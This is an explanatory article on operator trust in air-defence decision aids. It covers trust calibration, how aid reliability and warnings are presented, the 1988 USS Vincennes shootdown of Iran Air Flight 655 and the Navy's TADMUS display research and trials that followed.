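# Trust in AI decision aids for air defence: displays, recommendations and the human–machine team

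## What air-defence operators decide, and what it means to trust an aid

Air defence means finding aircraft, missiles and drones and stopping the hostile ones before they reach a ship, a base or a city. Operators sit at consoles in a command post on land or in a ship's combat information centre. They seldom see the object they are judging, only a symbol that software has drawn from radar returns and other sensor data. They have minutes, sometimes seconds, to decide what the symbol represents and whether to fire. They may shoot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft by mistake, or let an attacker through.

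A decision aid is software that assesses the situation or proposes an action but leaves the decision to a human. Air-defence crews have worked with such aids for decades, and armed forces now want AI in them. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon is looking for AI that can help make sense of the confusion of missile defence. According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*, senior US military leaders also see a key role for AI in the command-and-control system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

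Whether an aid helps depends on how good it is and on what the crew does with it. With the same display, one crew may follow a bad warning and another may ignore a good one. Researchers therefore study trust and the design choices that raise or lower it, such as what the display shows, how a recommendation is worded, and whether the operator can see how reliable the aid is. Much of the research predates today's AI, and some comes from outside air defence.

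### From radar contact to order to fire

If a contact appears 60 kilometres from an airbase and closes at 250 metres a second, the crew has four minutes before it arrives. Roux and van Vuuren (2007) review the software behind ground-based air defence in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*. They divide the work among a sensor operator, an air picture manager, a fire control operator and the crew of a fire unit (a gun or a missile launcher). Ships use other titles for much the same jobs.

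The first stage is detection and tracking, which is mostly automated. Each sensor's software turns raw returns into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, height and presumed identity. The sensor operator controls the equipment and filters its output. Other software then combines the tracks from all the sensors into one track per aircraft. People decide little at this stage, and a mistake, such as giving one aircraft two track numbers, is easy to miss because everything later builds on it.

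The air picture manager is responsible for identifying the track, and can mark it as friendly, hostile or unknown and set the type of aircraft. The computer supplies the rules for the surrounding airspace and the result of the identification friend or foe (IFF) check, an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the equipment may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code.

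Experienced crews therefore look at more than IFF. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* (2002) summarised a series of studies with US Navy air-defence personnel and listed 18 cues, of which a participant typically used between 6 and 13. The aircraft's origin carried the most weight, followed by IFF, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to a commercial air route and radar emissions. Participants began by guessing the type of aircraft, such as an airliner, and compared each cue with what they would expect from that type. When the data conflicted with the guess, they showed no sign of dropping it, and in about 36% of those cases they gave an explanation that reconciled the two. If operators treat a computer's label in the same way, the first label they see may affect how they interpret all later data.

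Tracks marked hostile or unknown normally go on to threat evaluation, where software ranks them and the fire control operator decides whether to accept the ranking. Hammond, in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, calls this prioritisation a critical step in naval combat and says crews increasingly need real-time aids for it. It involves assessing both capability and intent. Capability, the power to do damage, is fairly simple to assess from the type of aircraft, its weapons and its distance. Intent is hard to assess because, for example, an aircraft descending towards an airbase may be attacking it or landing there.

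Older aids handle this with explicit rules. In the algorithm that Liebhaber and Feher describe, each type of aircraft starts with a baseline rating, and each cue moves it up or down on a scale from 1 to 7. In coastal waters, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers and sailors, and fell within the range of the humans' own ratings. This agreement with experts is useful, but it does not show that either the experts or the algorithm assessed the aircraft correctly.

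The next step is weapon assignment, where the computer proposes which fire unit should take which threat. It can go through the threats one at a time, giving the best available weapon to the most dangerous, or it can look for the best overall plan. For example, two launchers with one missile each might face two threats. Launcher 1 has a 90% chance of hitting the more dangerous threat and an 80% chance of hitting the other. Launcher 2 has an 80% chance of hitting the more dangerous threat and a 10% chance of hitting the other. Working threat by threat, the software assigns launcher 1 to the more dangerous threat and launcher 2 to the other, so the crew can expect one hit in total. Swapping the launchers raises the expected number to 1.6, and is the better plan unless the first threat is more than seven times as dangerous as the second. But the swap looks like a mistake to an operator watching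 only the first threat, because the computer has given that threat the launcher less likely to hit it. With many threats and weapons, nobody can check the arithmetic by eye. Roux and van Vuuren class the general problem as NP-complete, meaning no one knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

Finally, the fire control operator sends an engagement order. The fire unit may already have received a warning order to start following the target. The fire unit's operator replies that the unit will comply or cannot, tracks the target, judges whether an engagement is possible, and fires. The unit reports tracking, firing and success to the command post, and the cycle starts again. Two people therefore act between the computer's proposal and the missile launch, but the fire unit's operator sees mostly what the fire control operator has passed on.

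### Three levels of human control

In that sequence a human approves each shot, but this is only one of several arrangements. Under manual control, the operator reads the data, works out the options, picks one and carries it out. With approval of each shot, the computer proposes an action and nothing fires until a person agrees. Under supervisory control, the machine selects and engages targets while a person watches and can intervene. A scale by the psychologist Mica Endsley, which Roux and van Vuuren adopt, has finer divisions. It distinguishes a computer that offers several options from one that recommends a single best option and asks for consent, and it adds a fully automated level at which the human has no part.

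The Pentagon sorts weapons by a similar idea. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 during a 90-day official review of those definitions, sets out three classes. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, an arrangement often called having a human "in the loop". An operator-supervised weapon has a human "on the loop" who can step in. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. The semi-autonomous class only loosely matches approval of each shot, since an operator may select a whole formation once and leave the individual shots to the weapon. A weapon's class also depends on policy as much as engineering. Some weapons that could run unsupervised require a human decision because their users chose that rule.

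Official rules do not settle which level a crew should use. The US Department of War requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes this alongside the British phrase "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In all three, the meaning of "appropriate" depends on the circumstances, and in air defence time matters most. Roux and van Vuuren describe South African doctrine as requiring the fire control operator to send the order manually before any engagement goes ahead. In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) argue that the level should change with the situation, with more automated engagement when people have too little time to weigh options. The US Army's Patriot missile system has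 both operator-ordered and automated engagement modes.

The choice of level changes what counts as relying on the machine. When each shot needs approval, the operator relies on the aid by taking an action, such as pressing a button. Under supervisory control, the operator relies on it by doing nothing, so someone who is distracted or has not understood an alert relies on the machine without having decided to. Research cited by Roux and van Vuuren also found that operators were poor passive monitors of automated systems, however simple or complex the events they watched.

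### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard account of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research about trust between people. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust can lead a person to intend to rely on a machine, but whether they actually do so also depends on factors such as workload, self-confidence and time.

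Operators' reliance on an aid can therefore differ from their trust in it. A ship's crew whose aid has raised three false alarms since breakfast might not believe a fourth warning, but still fire because it shows a missile thirty seconds away and they have no time to check. A missile battery's crew might think highly of its weapon-assignment planner but never use it, because loading the data takes two minutes and they have never had that long during a raid. Lee and See describe this second case, noting that operators may lack the time to engage automation they trust, or may find that the effort outweighs the benefit. An observer who only counted how often each crew followed its aid would wrongly conclude that the first crew trusted its aid and the second did not.

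An aid's trustworthiness is how well it performs in the conditions at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this overtrust, which leads to misuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They call trust that falls short of what the aid can do distrust, also known as under-trust. It leads people to leave useful help unused, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. Trust that matches the aid's capability is calibrated.

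Trust that matches an aid's capability on average is not enough, and Lee and See add two refinements that are important in air defence. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If an aid identifies 99% of aircraft correctly in clear conditions and 60% under jamming, but the operator's confidence drops only from "high" to "fairly high", resolution is poor. Specificity is whether the operator trusts the right part of the system at the right time. An operator may have good reason to trust the tracking but not the identification, or to trust the identification only until jamming starts. General scepticism is no substitute for either. In one experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 19%.

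Lee and See divide the evidence people use to form trust into three kinds: what the automation has done so far (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it for (purpose). Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI* recounts an incident aboard an aircraft carrier that shows what can happen when an operator does not know how the automation works. The ship was training off Virginia when a junior watchstander reported a dangerous aerial threat to the tactical action officer. The officer nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that, given the area and the range, the threat could not be there. The watchstander did not know that a setting in the software labelled every track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The officer stopped trusting the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to win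 that trust back.

Dorton and Harper also collected nine stories of trust gained or lost from people who had used AI tools in naval intelligence. All five stories of lost trust involved poor understanding of the tool. Nine recollections are thin evidence, and intelligence analysts usually have more time than operators facing a missile. The carrier incident shows more clearly how an operator can misunderstand software that may have worked exactly as its programmers intended. The label was reasonable as a warning of the worst the object could be, but the watchstander read it as an identification.

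### What the screen shows, and what "95% accurate" hides

The fault in that case lay in the representation, which here means the form in which an aid shows the situation, its own judgement and its uncertainty. Representation includes whether the aid gives status information ("unknown aircraft, descending") or a recommendation ("engage with launcher 2"), and whether it shows the evidence beside the verdict. Research on trust in AI also uses the word for the form the AI itself takes, which may be software embedded in another system, a character on a screen or a robot. The two can vary independently. For example, a designer may give an aid a name and a voice to make it seem a teammate without changing how the screen shows the evidence.

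Even an accurate number can be a poor way to present information. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and that the aid flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the others.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| All tracks | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 tracks are hostile. An aid that flags 95% of the hostile tracks and correctly leaves 95% of the rest unflagged gets 950 of the 1,000 right, so its designer can truthfully put "95% accurate" on the screen. But an operator who sees a warning needs to know how often warnings are right. The aid flags 19 hostile tracks and 49 others, so only 28% of its warnings are right. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in any case, because an aid that never flagged anything would score 98%.

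The reason is that hostile tracks are rare. Before any warning, the odds that a track is hostile are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A warning is 19 times as likely for a hostile track as for any other (95% against 5%), so by Bayes' rule it raises the odds to 19 to 49. The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If 200 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, as they might be during a large raid, the same aid would flag 190 hostile tracks and 40 others, and 83% of its warnings would be right. A well-calibrated crew should then trust its warnings far more, even though the software is the same.

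A warning that is right 28% of the time is still useful. It means the track is 14 times as likely to be hostile as before, which is a good reason to examine it more closely but not to fire. If a second source with the same error rates also indicated a hostile aircraft, the probability would rise to 88%, provided the two sources err independently. Two cues from the same faulty track will tend to be wrong together. How far to trust the aid when it gives no warning is a separate judgement. Only one unflagged track in 932 is hostile, but that aircraft still endangers the crew it is heading for.

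The screen could instead show a count, such as "In traffic like today's, about 19 of every 68 such warnings concern a hostile aircraft", with the evidence for and against in this case below it. Liebhaber and Feher's guidelines support much of this. They repeat an earlier recommendation to use base rates, the normal frequency of an event, to show how typical something is, and they propose bars that show how far each cue raises or lowers the threat rating. But they favour words over numbers for the rating itself. The officers they consulted distrusted a numerical rating as falsely precise and preferred "high", "medium" and "low". That objection is reasonable when the number sums up a subjective judgement. But "high" hides the base rate as much as "95%" does, and the operator can at least see where a count of past warnings comes from. Dorton and Harper also object to showing a score alone, arguing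 that no commander would act on an analyst's report that consisted only of ".79".

The count also has a weakness, because somebody must supply the base rate. On a long peacetime patrol, the ship's own records might supply it. In the first hour of a war, nobody knows what share of the tracks is hostile, so the display would have to show the base rate it assumes and let the crew change it.

AI also makes the aid's own error rates harder to determine. An engineer can open a rule-based aid and find the line that adds 1.8 for a speed of 500 knots. A modern AI aid typically learns its behaviour from examples, so there may be no such line, and its performance depends on whether the examples resembled the situation it now faces. Johnson and colleagues describe AI systems as non-deterministic, complex and adaptive, with failures whose causes may be hard to detect or predict, and they expect some future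 systems to keep learning in use. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists fabricated outputs, misclassification and opaque reasoning among the weaknesses of current military AI. Older aids also misclassified aircraft, and the carrier's watchstander found even a simple setting opaque, but someone could have explained that setting in a sentence.

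## The Vincennes shootdown and the display built in response

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus airliner, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and several of them believed it was descending towards the ship. The cruiser's combat system, Aegis, recorded the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles struck. The case matters for any decision aid, although Aegis was not AI in today's sense, because the captain received a false height even though the crew's consoles showed the correct one.

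### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. Its report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the data tapes from the ship's computers with the crew's testimony. Iran and Iraq were at war, and US warships were protecting tankers in the Gulf. That morning Vincennes and a frigate were firing on Iranian gunboats, one of which had shot at the cruiser's helicopter. One of the cruiser's guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

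The ship's radar picked up the airliner over the runway at Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away. Military and civil aircraft shared the airfield, and directives required US crews in the Gulf to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The airliner therefore had a hostile label before anyone examined its behaviour, much like the tracks on the carrier off Virginia. An operator looked for the flight in the airline timetable, but it had left 27 minutes late.

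About three minutes after the airliner took off, the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14. He had seen an IFF reply in Mode II, which military aircraft use, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis recorded only Mode III replies from the airliner, which both civil and military aircraft use. The investigators traced the likely cause to the separate IFF unit at the supervisor's console. The unit picked up replies from a window at a set distance, which the operator had to move by hand to keep it on the selected track. The supervisor had selected the airliner at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the window stayed over the airfield while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry a signal to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground, and he probably read that aircraft's reply as the airliner's.

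Another crew member then attached the tag "F-14" to the track on the large screen. One officer jumped up and told Captain Will Rogers that it was a "possible" commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers was mostly following the gunboats and relied on a senior air-defence officer beside him for the air picture. The airline pilot did not answer the ship's warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies, probably because he was busy with air traffic control and was not listening to them. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. When he turned the firing key, the aircraft was less than 12 nautical miles away and he had known of it for under four minutes.

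The tapes give the aircraft's height throughout, and the crew's recollections differ from them widely.

| Crew member | Aircraft's distance (nautical miles) | Height remembered (feet) | Height recorded (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air tracker | 25 | 12,000 | 8,400 |
| Combat systems coordinator | 22 | 10,300 | 9,200 |
| Air intercept controller | 15 | 7,700 | 11,000 |
| Air tracker | 10 | 7,800 | 12,950 |

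Some of these memories probably mix what the crew saw before the shot with what they saw after it. Thirty-three seconds after the first missile hit, the falling aircraft passed through 7,800 feet, and the investigators concluded that one controller had remembered that reading. But false reports did reach the captain before he fired. The heights he heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the officers, began calling out that it was descending, repeating his updates in every gap on the voice circuit. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these calls.

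The frigate USS Sides was also tracking the aircraft, from about 18 miles away. Her captain noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. His decision was easier because it was not heading for his ship, but the episode shows that a crew could read the climb correctly with the equipment of the time.

### How the numbers misled

When an operator on Vincennes selected a track, the console showed a block of text with its number, identity, course, speed, height and range. It gave only the current height, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the operator had to remember an earlier figure and subtract. Flight 655 climbed at about 1,800 feet a minute, so two readings ten seconds apart would have differed by some 300 feet, perhaps 11,200 and then 11,500. Operators had to do this simple subtraction while switching between tracks during a gunfight, remembering the first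 figure as they read others that looked just like it.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, say the lack of a historical trace contributed to the mistake. They note that five people at separate displays reported a descent. If all five misread correct displays in the same way, they were probably influencing one another. The official review could not establish that the witnesses had reached the belief independently.

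The large screens in front of the captain showed identity tags but could not show live altitude. On those screens, the command team could see the mistaken "F-14" label but not the aircraft's climb, which was evidence against that label.

The investigators also suggested that the coordinator had confused range with height, or had called out ranges that others took for heights. As the aircraft closed from 11 nautical miles to 10 and then 9, someone who heard only "eleven, ten, nine" could have thought it was descending from 11,000 feet to 9,000. The crew reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate this mistake would produce. This match does not prove the explanation, but it shows how easily listeners on a crowded voice circuit can misunderstand numbers given without units.

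Track numbers were another possible source of error. Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. Sides had reported it as 4131, and the cruiser's computer matched the two tracks and adopted 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who entered the old number would then have seen data for the wrong aircraft. The tapes show that one operator did select 4474 for five seconds, while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, though its recorded speed was about 380.

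The Department of Defense investigators nevertheless rejected the idea that track numbers had been mixed up over the data link, because no two aircraft had held the same number at the same time. But someone could still have used an outdated number. The tapes could not settle this because they did not record what the captain and his two senior officers had selected on their consoles.

### Display, stress or command

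Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. He attributed much of the error to stress. A medical team he consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously distorts new data to fit that expectation. The coordinator was convinced that he was watching an F-14, and an attacking F-14 would be likely to descend.

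General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the findings, put more weight on the senior air-defence officer. This officer passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout directly in front of him. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Crist thought the officer's last report to the captain might have been pivotal. Crist also criticised how the crew was organised, because an inexperienced officer held the post that should have provided a second check.

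Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the height report had changed the outcome, because without it the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was closing on him, ignoring warnings and low enough to attack. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. But he also wanted better displays, including one on the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

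Crowe had first given the public the crew's version, in which the plane was diving outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew, although the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* noted that one officer had been at fault for not verifying what he told the captain. The Secretary of Defense ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported.

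People outside the chain of command disagreed too. A panel of psychologists told Congress that the cause was a predictable failure of human judgement under intense stress, which complex technology had made worse. Hutchins and colleagues also cite W. P. Gruner, who argued that the system presented data faster than people could understand it. According to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*, some analysts blamed Rogers for being too aggressive. His ship had entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight with the gunboats.

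The evidence partly supports the criticism of the display. The readout showed no height history, which made the climb easy to misread, and the large screen showed no height at all, which made the mistake hard to catch. But the senior air-defence officer did not look at his console, so a better readout there would have helped him only if it had caught his eye or he had trusted it more than what his colleagues were saying. In Lee and See's terms, the crew's trust lacked specificity, because they trusted an IFF indication they should have doubted and neglected an accurate height reading.

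### How commanders size up a contact

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It also had in mind the frigate USS Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft had hit in 1987 after her commander judged the aircraft no threat. A display that only made crews slower to fire would have reduced the risk of shooting down another airliner but increased the risk of failing to stop a real attack.

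Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe the programme's prototype display in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, which misdates the Vincennes shootdown to 1986. They designed the display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who runs the fight on the captain's behalf. They began with an earlier analysis of 183 decisions that such officers made in 14 real incidents aboard Aegis cruisers. Of these, 103 were about what was going on and 80 were about what to do. Only 20 of those 80 were meant to end the incident. With the rest, officers sought more information, managed their resources or put the ship in a better position.

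To assess the situation, officers used feature matching in 87% of cases, comparing what they saw with situations they already knew. For example, a fast, low aircraft on a direct course resembles an attack. In 12% of cases they built a story, a new explanation that connected facts that did not fit a familiar pattern. When choosing what to do, they recognised a known tactic that fitted the rules of engagement in 94% of cases. In the remaining 6% they worked out a strategy from past experience. Hutchins and colleagues give slightly different percentages for the same analysis, but the overall pattern is the same. These commanders rarely listed and compared their options, although older decision aids assumed they would.

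The percentages describe how officers make decisions but do not show that this approach works. Feature matching is quick, but it could also plausibly explain how the crew of Vincennes concluded from a few cues that the aircraft was an F-14. A display that makes matching easier could also make wrong matches easier. The designers therefore needed to support fast recognition while giving officers a reason to question their matches.

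Tests with existing equipment showed where officers needed help. In a simulator, six pairs of commanding and tactical action officers worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 contacts of interest. Hutchins and colleagues counted an average of 14 tactically significant errors, meaning those that could lead to deaths or serious political embarrassment. The officers carried out only half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Many mistakes were lapses of memory. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending, as the Vincennes crew had done in combat.

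### The panels of the TADMUS display

Morrison and colleagues wanted the system to support officers' decisions, not automate them. It would present data already available on the ship in a more useful form, with as little filtering as possible. They chose this approach partly because officers who had tried earlier versions wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to fire, according to *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, a companion paper by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison. Almost everything on the display was therefore status information, and an officer could check the grounds for any conclusion before acting on it.

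The track profile addressed the Vincennes problem most directly. It showed the selected aircraft's path from the side, plotting height against distance from the ship, and replayed that path each time an officer selected the track. Flight 655 would have appeared as a line rising steadily as it approached, so nobody would have had to remember earlier altitude readings. The panel also showed where the aircraft's weapons could reach the ship and where the ship's weapons could reach the aircraft, so an officer could see how soon the aircraft would enter either zone.

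The text readout remained, with an arrow added beside the height to show whether it was rising, steady or falling. The arrow conveys much less than the profile, but it takes less room, and an officer can see the trend at a glance instead of subtracting one height from another. It doesn't help someone who never looks at the readout.

The response manager, below the profile, charted the actions that the ship's orders prescribed for such a contact. Each action, such as a radio warning or electronic jamming, had a bar that ran from the earliest useful moment to the latest. A pointer marked the aircraft's current position on this scale, and colours distinguished completed actions from pending ones. The panel came close to recommending actions, because it showed officers which ones were due. But the pointer also showed the reason, which was that the aircraft had come within the range where the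 action would work.

A further panel, "basis for assessment", was meant for contacts that did not fit a familiar pattern. The officer chose an assessment (threat, non-threat or unknown), and the panel listed the evidence for and against it and the assumptions needed to accept it. The idea came from research on jurors, who tend to arrange the evidence at a trial into a story and choose the verdict that fits. People can fit almost any inconvenient fact into a story by adding an assumption, so the panel showed those assumptions for the officer to question.

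For Flight 655 at 20 nautical miles, with "threat" selected, such a panel might have looked like this:

| Evidence for a threat | Evidence against | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Left an airfield that military aircraft use | Climbing through 10,000 feet | It carries a weapon that can hit a ship |
| Closing on a constant bearing | Inside a civil air route | The pilot can hear the warnings |
| No answer to warnings | Mode III replies, as from an airliner | The single Mode II reply came from this aircraft |
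| One Mode II reply, with a code linked to F-14s | No radar signals detected | The lack of radar signals is deliberate |

The third column is the most useful, because the operator can use it to decide what to check. If the case for a threat depends on a single Mode II reply, the operator can query the aircraft again with the listening window in the right place. The tactical information coordinator on Vincennes repeated the query and got only Mode III, but the aircraft kept its F-14 label. Morrison and colleagues give a similar example, in which the ship sends a friendly aircraft to see whether a suspicious one is carrying weapons.

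The designers hoped this layout would counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Hutchins and colleagues cite a study of US Army intelligence analysts in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions reduced the bias. That is encouraging, though intelligence analysis is a different task. The layout could also have the opposite effect, because a list of assumptions could give a hurried officer ready-made excuses for keeping the first guess. Liebhaber and Feher's participants explained away conflicting data about a third of the time. The panel could also make errors in the system's data look like facts, for example if an operator entered "F-14" by mistake and the panel listed it as evidence.

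Other parts of the display ranked the contacts by priority and listed recent alerts, to keep officers from fixating on one track while another grew dangerous. The system also labelled each contact a threat or a non-threat. The line between supporting a decision and automating part of it was not sharp, because the system made the first assessment, which officers were free to reject.

### Eight teams in a simulator

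Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams, each centred on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many contacts in a short time and several whose intentions were hard to read. Each team played four scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order of scenarios and conditions so that practice would not favour either condition, and gave the teams training and two practice runs. The version they tested lacked the integrated map and some other features of the later design, DSS-2.

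Expert observers noted once a minute whether the officers were attending to the new display, and the officers were doing so in 66% of the samples. Commanding officers used it somewhat more than tactical action officers, mainly to follow what individual aircraft were doing and which responses were still due. Both spent most of their time with the display on its upper panels, which held the text summary, the track profile and the response manager.

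The researchers also stopped at set times to ask each team which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. By the end, teams with and without it did about equally well, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Identifying these contacts early is still useful because it gives the crew time to warn an aircraft or send someone to look at it.

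Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not differ from teams without it in how often they warned aircraft or illuminated them with fire-control radar. Morrison and colleagues suggest that a commander with a good picture may reasonably hold back from such provocative steps. That may be right, but then either more or fewer warnings could count in the display's favour, which makes the result hard to use as evidence. The paper also gives no count of mistaken engagements. Its results are therefore more relevant to the danger of failing to defend the ship in time, as happened on Stark, than to the danger of shooting down an airliner by mistake, as happened with Flight 655.

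Crews talked less when they had the prototype, and they exchanged sensor data by voice significantly less often, presumably because the officers could read the data themselves. About a fifth of all messages tried to clear up confusion, and with the prototype fewer of these concerned speed and height, electronic signals or the identity of tracks. Questions about where a track was on the map stayed as common as before, which makes sense because the prototype was not linked to the map. This match between what the display showed and what crews asked about less often is some of the best evidence that officers used its contents.

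Requests to clarify ambiguous orders were slightly more common with the prototype, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers saw officers refer to tracks more precisely when using it, and thought this had encouraged others to ask when an order was vague. A habit of asking which track was meant might have helped the Vincennes crew more than another display.

False reports about Flight 655 spread by voice, so officers who read its height for themselves would have had some protection. But the crew also raised doubts by voice, such as the suggestion that the aircraft might be commercial. If everyone takes the picture from one display and stops asking questions, a wrong picture may last longer.

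The officers rated the system's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5. They liked the quick graphical panels best and found the text-heavy ones harder to use. They used the "basis for assessment" panel less than the upper panels but rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, especially when data conflicted and they had time to read the panel.

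One panel, "Comparison to norms", showed a row of coloured squares, one for each of eight characteristics such as height or electronic emissions. Each square's colour indicated whether the aircraft's value fitted a typical threat or a typical non-threat. In principle, this panel most directly supported feature matching, the method officers used 87% of the time. But officers did not much like it or use it as the designers had intended, and the designers dropped it from DSS-2.

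Hutchins and colleagues report that officers did value one feature of the panel. They could move the cursor over a square to see the underlying data, such as the type of radar an aircraft was using and the missile associated with it, without interrupting a colleague. The panel was meant to give them a judgement, but they used it to look up facts.

The coloured squares may also have hidden too much information. An aircraft between 10,000 and 20,000 feet could be an airliner or an attacker, and a square has to reduce that overlap to a few categories. The track profile showed the pattern and let officers do the matching themselves. The trial did not test this explanation, but the squares' failure shows that experts may not want a display even if it copies the way they think.

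### Use, usefulness and trust

Neither the 66% nor the high ratings show that officers trusted the display. Officers may look at a screen only to check it against another, and they may rate its information as useful while doubting the system's threat assessments. The paper's abstract also says the prototype increased confidence and reduced workload, but the results section reports no measure of either.

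The trial also did not show whether any trust was calibrated. To test this, the researchers would have needed runs in which the display was sometimes wrong, for instance because it showed another aircraft's data or labelled an airliner a threat. They could then have seen whether officers relied on it less in those cases and still used the parts that were right. The published results include no such test. Experts can come to trust a display that works well in two practice runs and two scenarios, and still be misled when it later fails.

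The comparison has other limits. Teams with the prototype had an extra display alongside their usual ones, so the benefit may have come partly from more screen space and easier access to data. The researchers lacked the resources to measure each panel's effect separately, so it is unknown how much the altitude history or the list of evidence contributed. The sample was also small, with only eight teams. The statistical test for the fall in spoken sensor data has 15 degrees of freedom, which suggests 16 comparisons from those eight teams. Two results from the same team are not fully independent, so the test may overstate the strength of the evidence.

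The officers' requests are more informative about trust than their ratings. They asked to be able to override the system's priorities and threat assessments. Morrison and colleagues explain that officers reach a conclusion about a track and then use it to work on the next question. An officer who has decided that a contact is harmless does not want the computer to keep treating it as the most urgent threat. The request shows that these experts accepted the display as a source of information but kept the final judgement for themselves, as its designers had hoped.

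Allowing an override also carries a risk. A crew as sure as the one on Vincennes that it was facing an F-14 could override a correct assessment, and everything based on the override would then be wrong. Whether an override corrects an error or introduces one depends on the operator's skill in telling good advice from bad, which a display can only partly supply. The programme's last phase therefore turned to training as well. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, set out plans to study how the display system and training could work together.

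## Aircraft-identification experiments: status, advice and stated reliability

Unlike the TADMUS team, other laboratory researchers deliberately had a simulated aid give wrong answers at a known rate and recorded how often people followed those answers. Most of these experiments date from 1985 to 2011. The aids were simple programs and few of the participants were soldiers, so the percentages do not apply to a present-day crew with an AI aid. The experiments are more useful for comparing one form of help with another.

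They bear on two design choices: whether the aid gives status information or a recommendation, and whether it shows how often it is right.

### Status or recommendation

Crocoll and Coury's *Status or Recommendation* (1990), a paper for the annual meeting of the Human Factors Society, compared status information (the identity of an aircraft) with recommendations (whether to engage it). In a simulated air-defence task, 32 people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Depending on the condition, they had no aid or an aid that gave them status information, a recommendation, or both.

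When the aid was right, all three kinds of help improved performance by about the same amount. A correct recommendation had no clear advantage over a correct identification, even though it saved the operator a step. When the aid was wrong, its errors reduced performance least among people who had only status information. Showing the status beside the recommendation protected people less than leaving the recommendation out.

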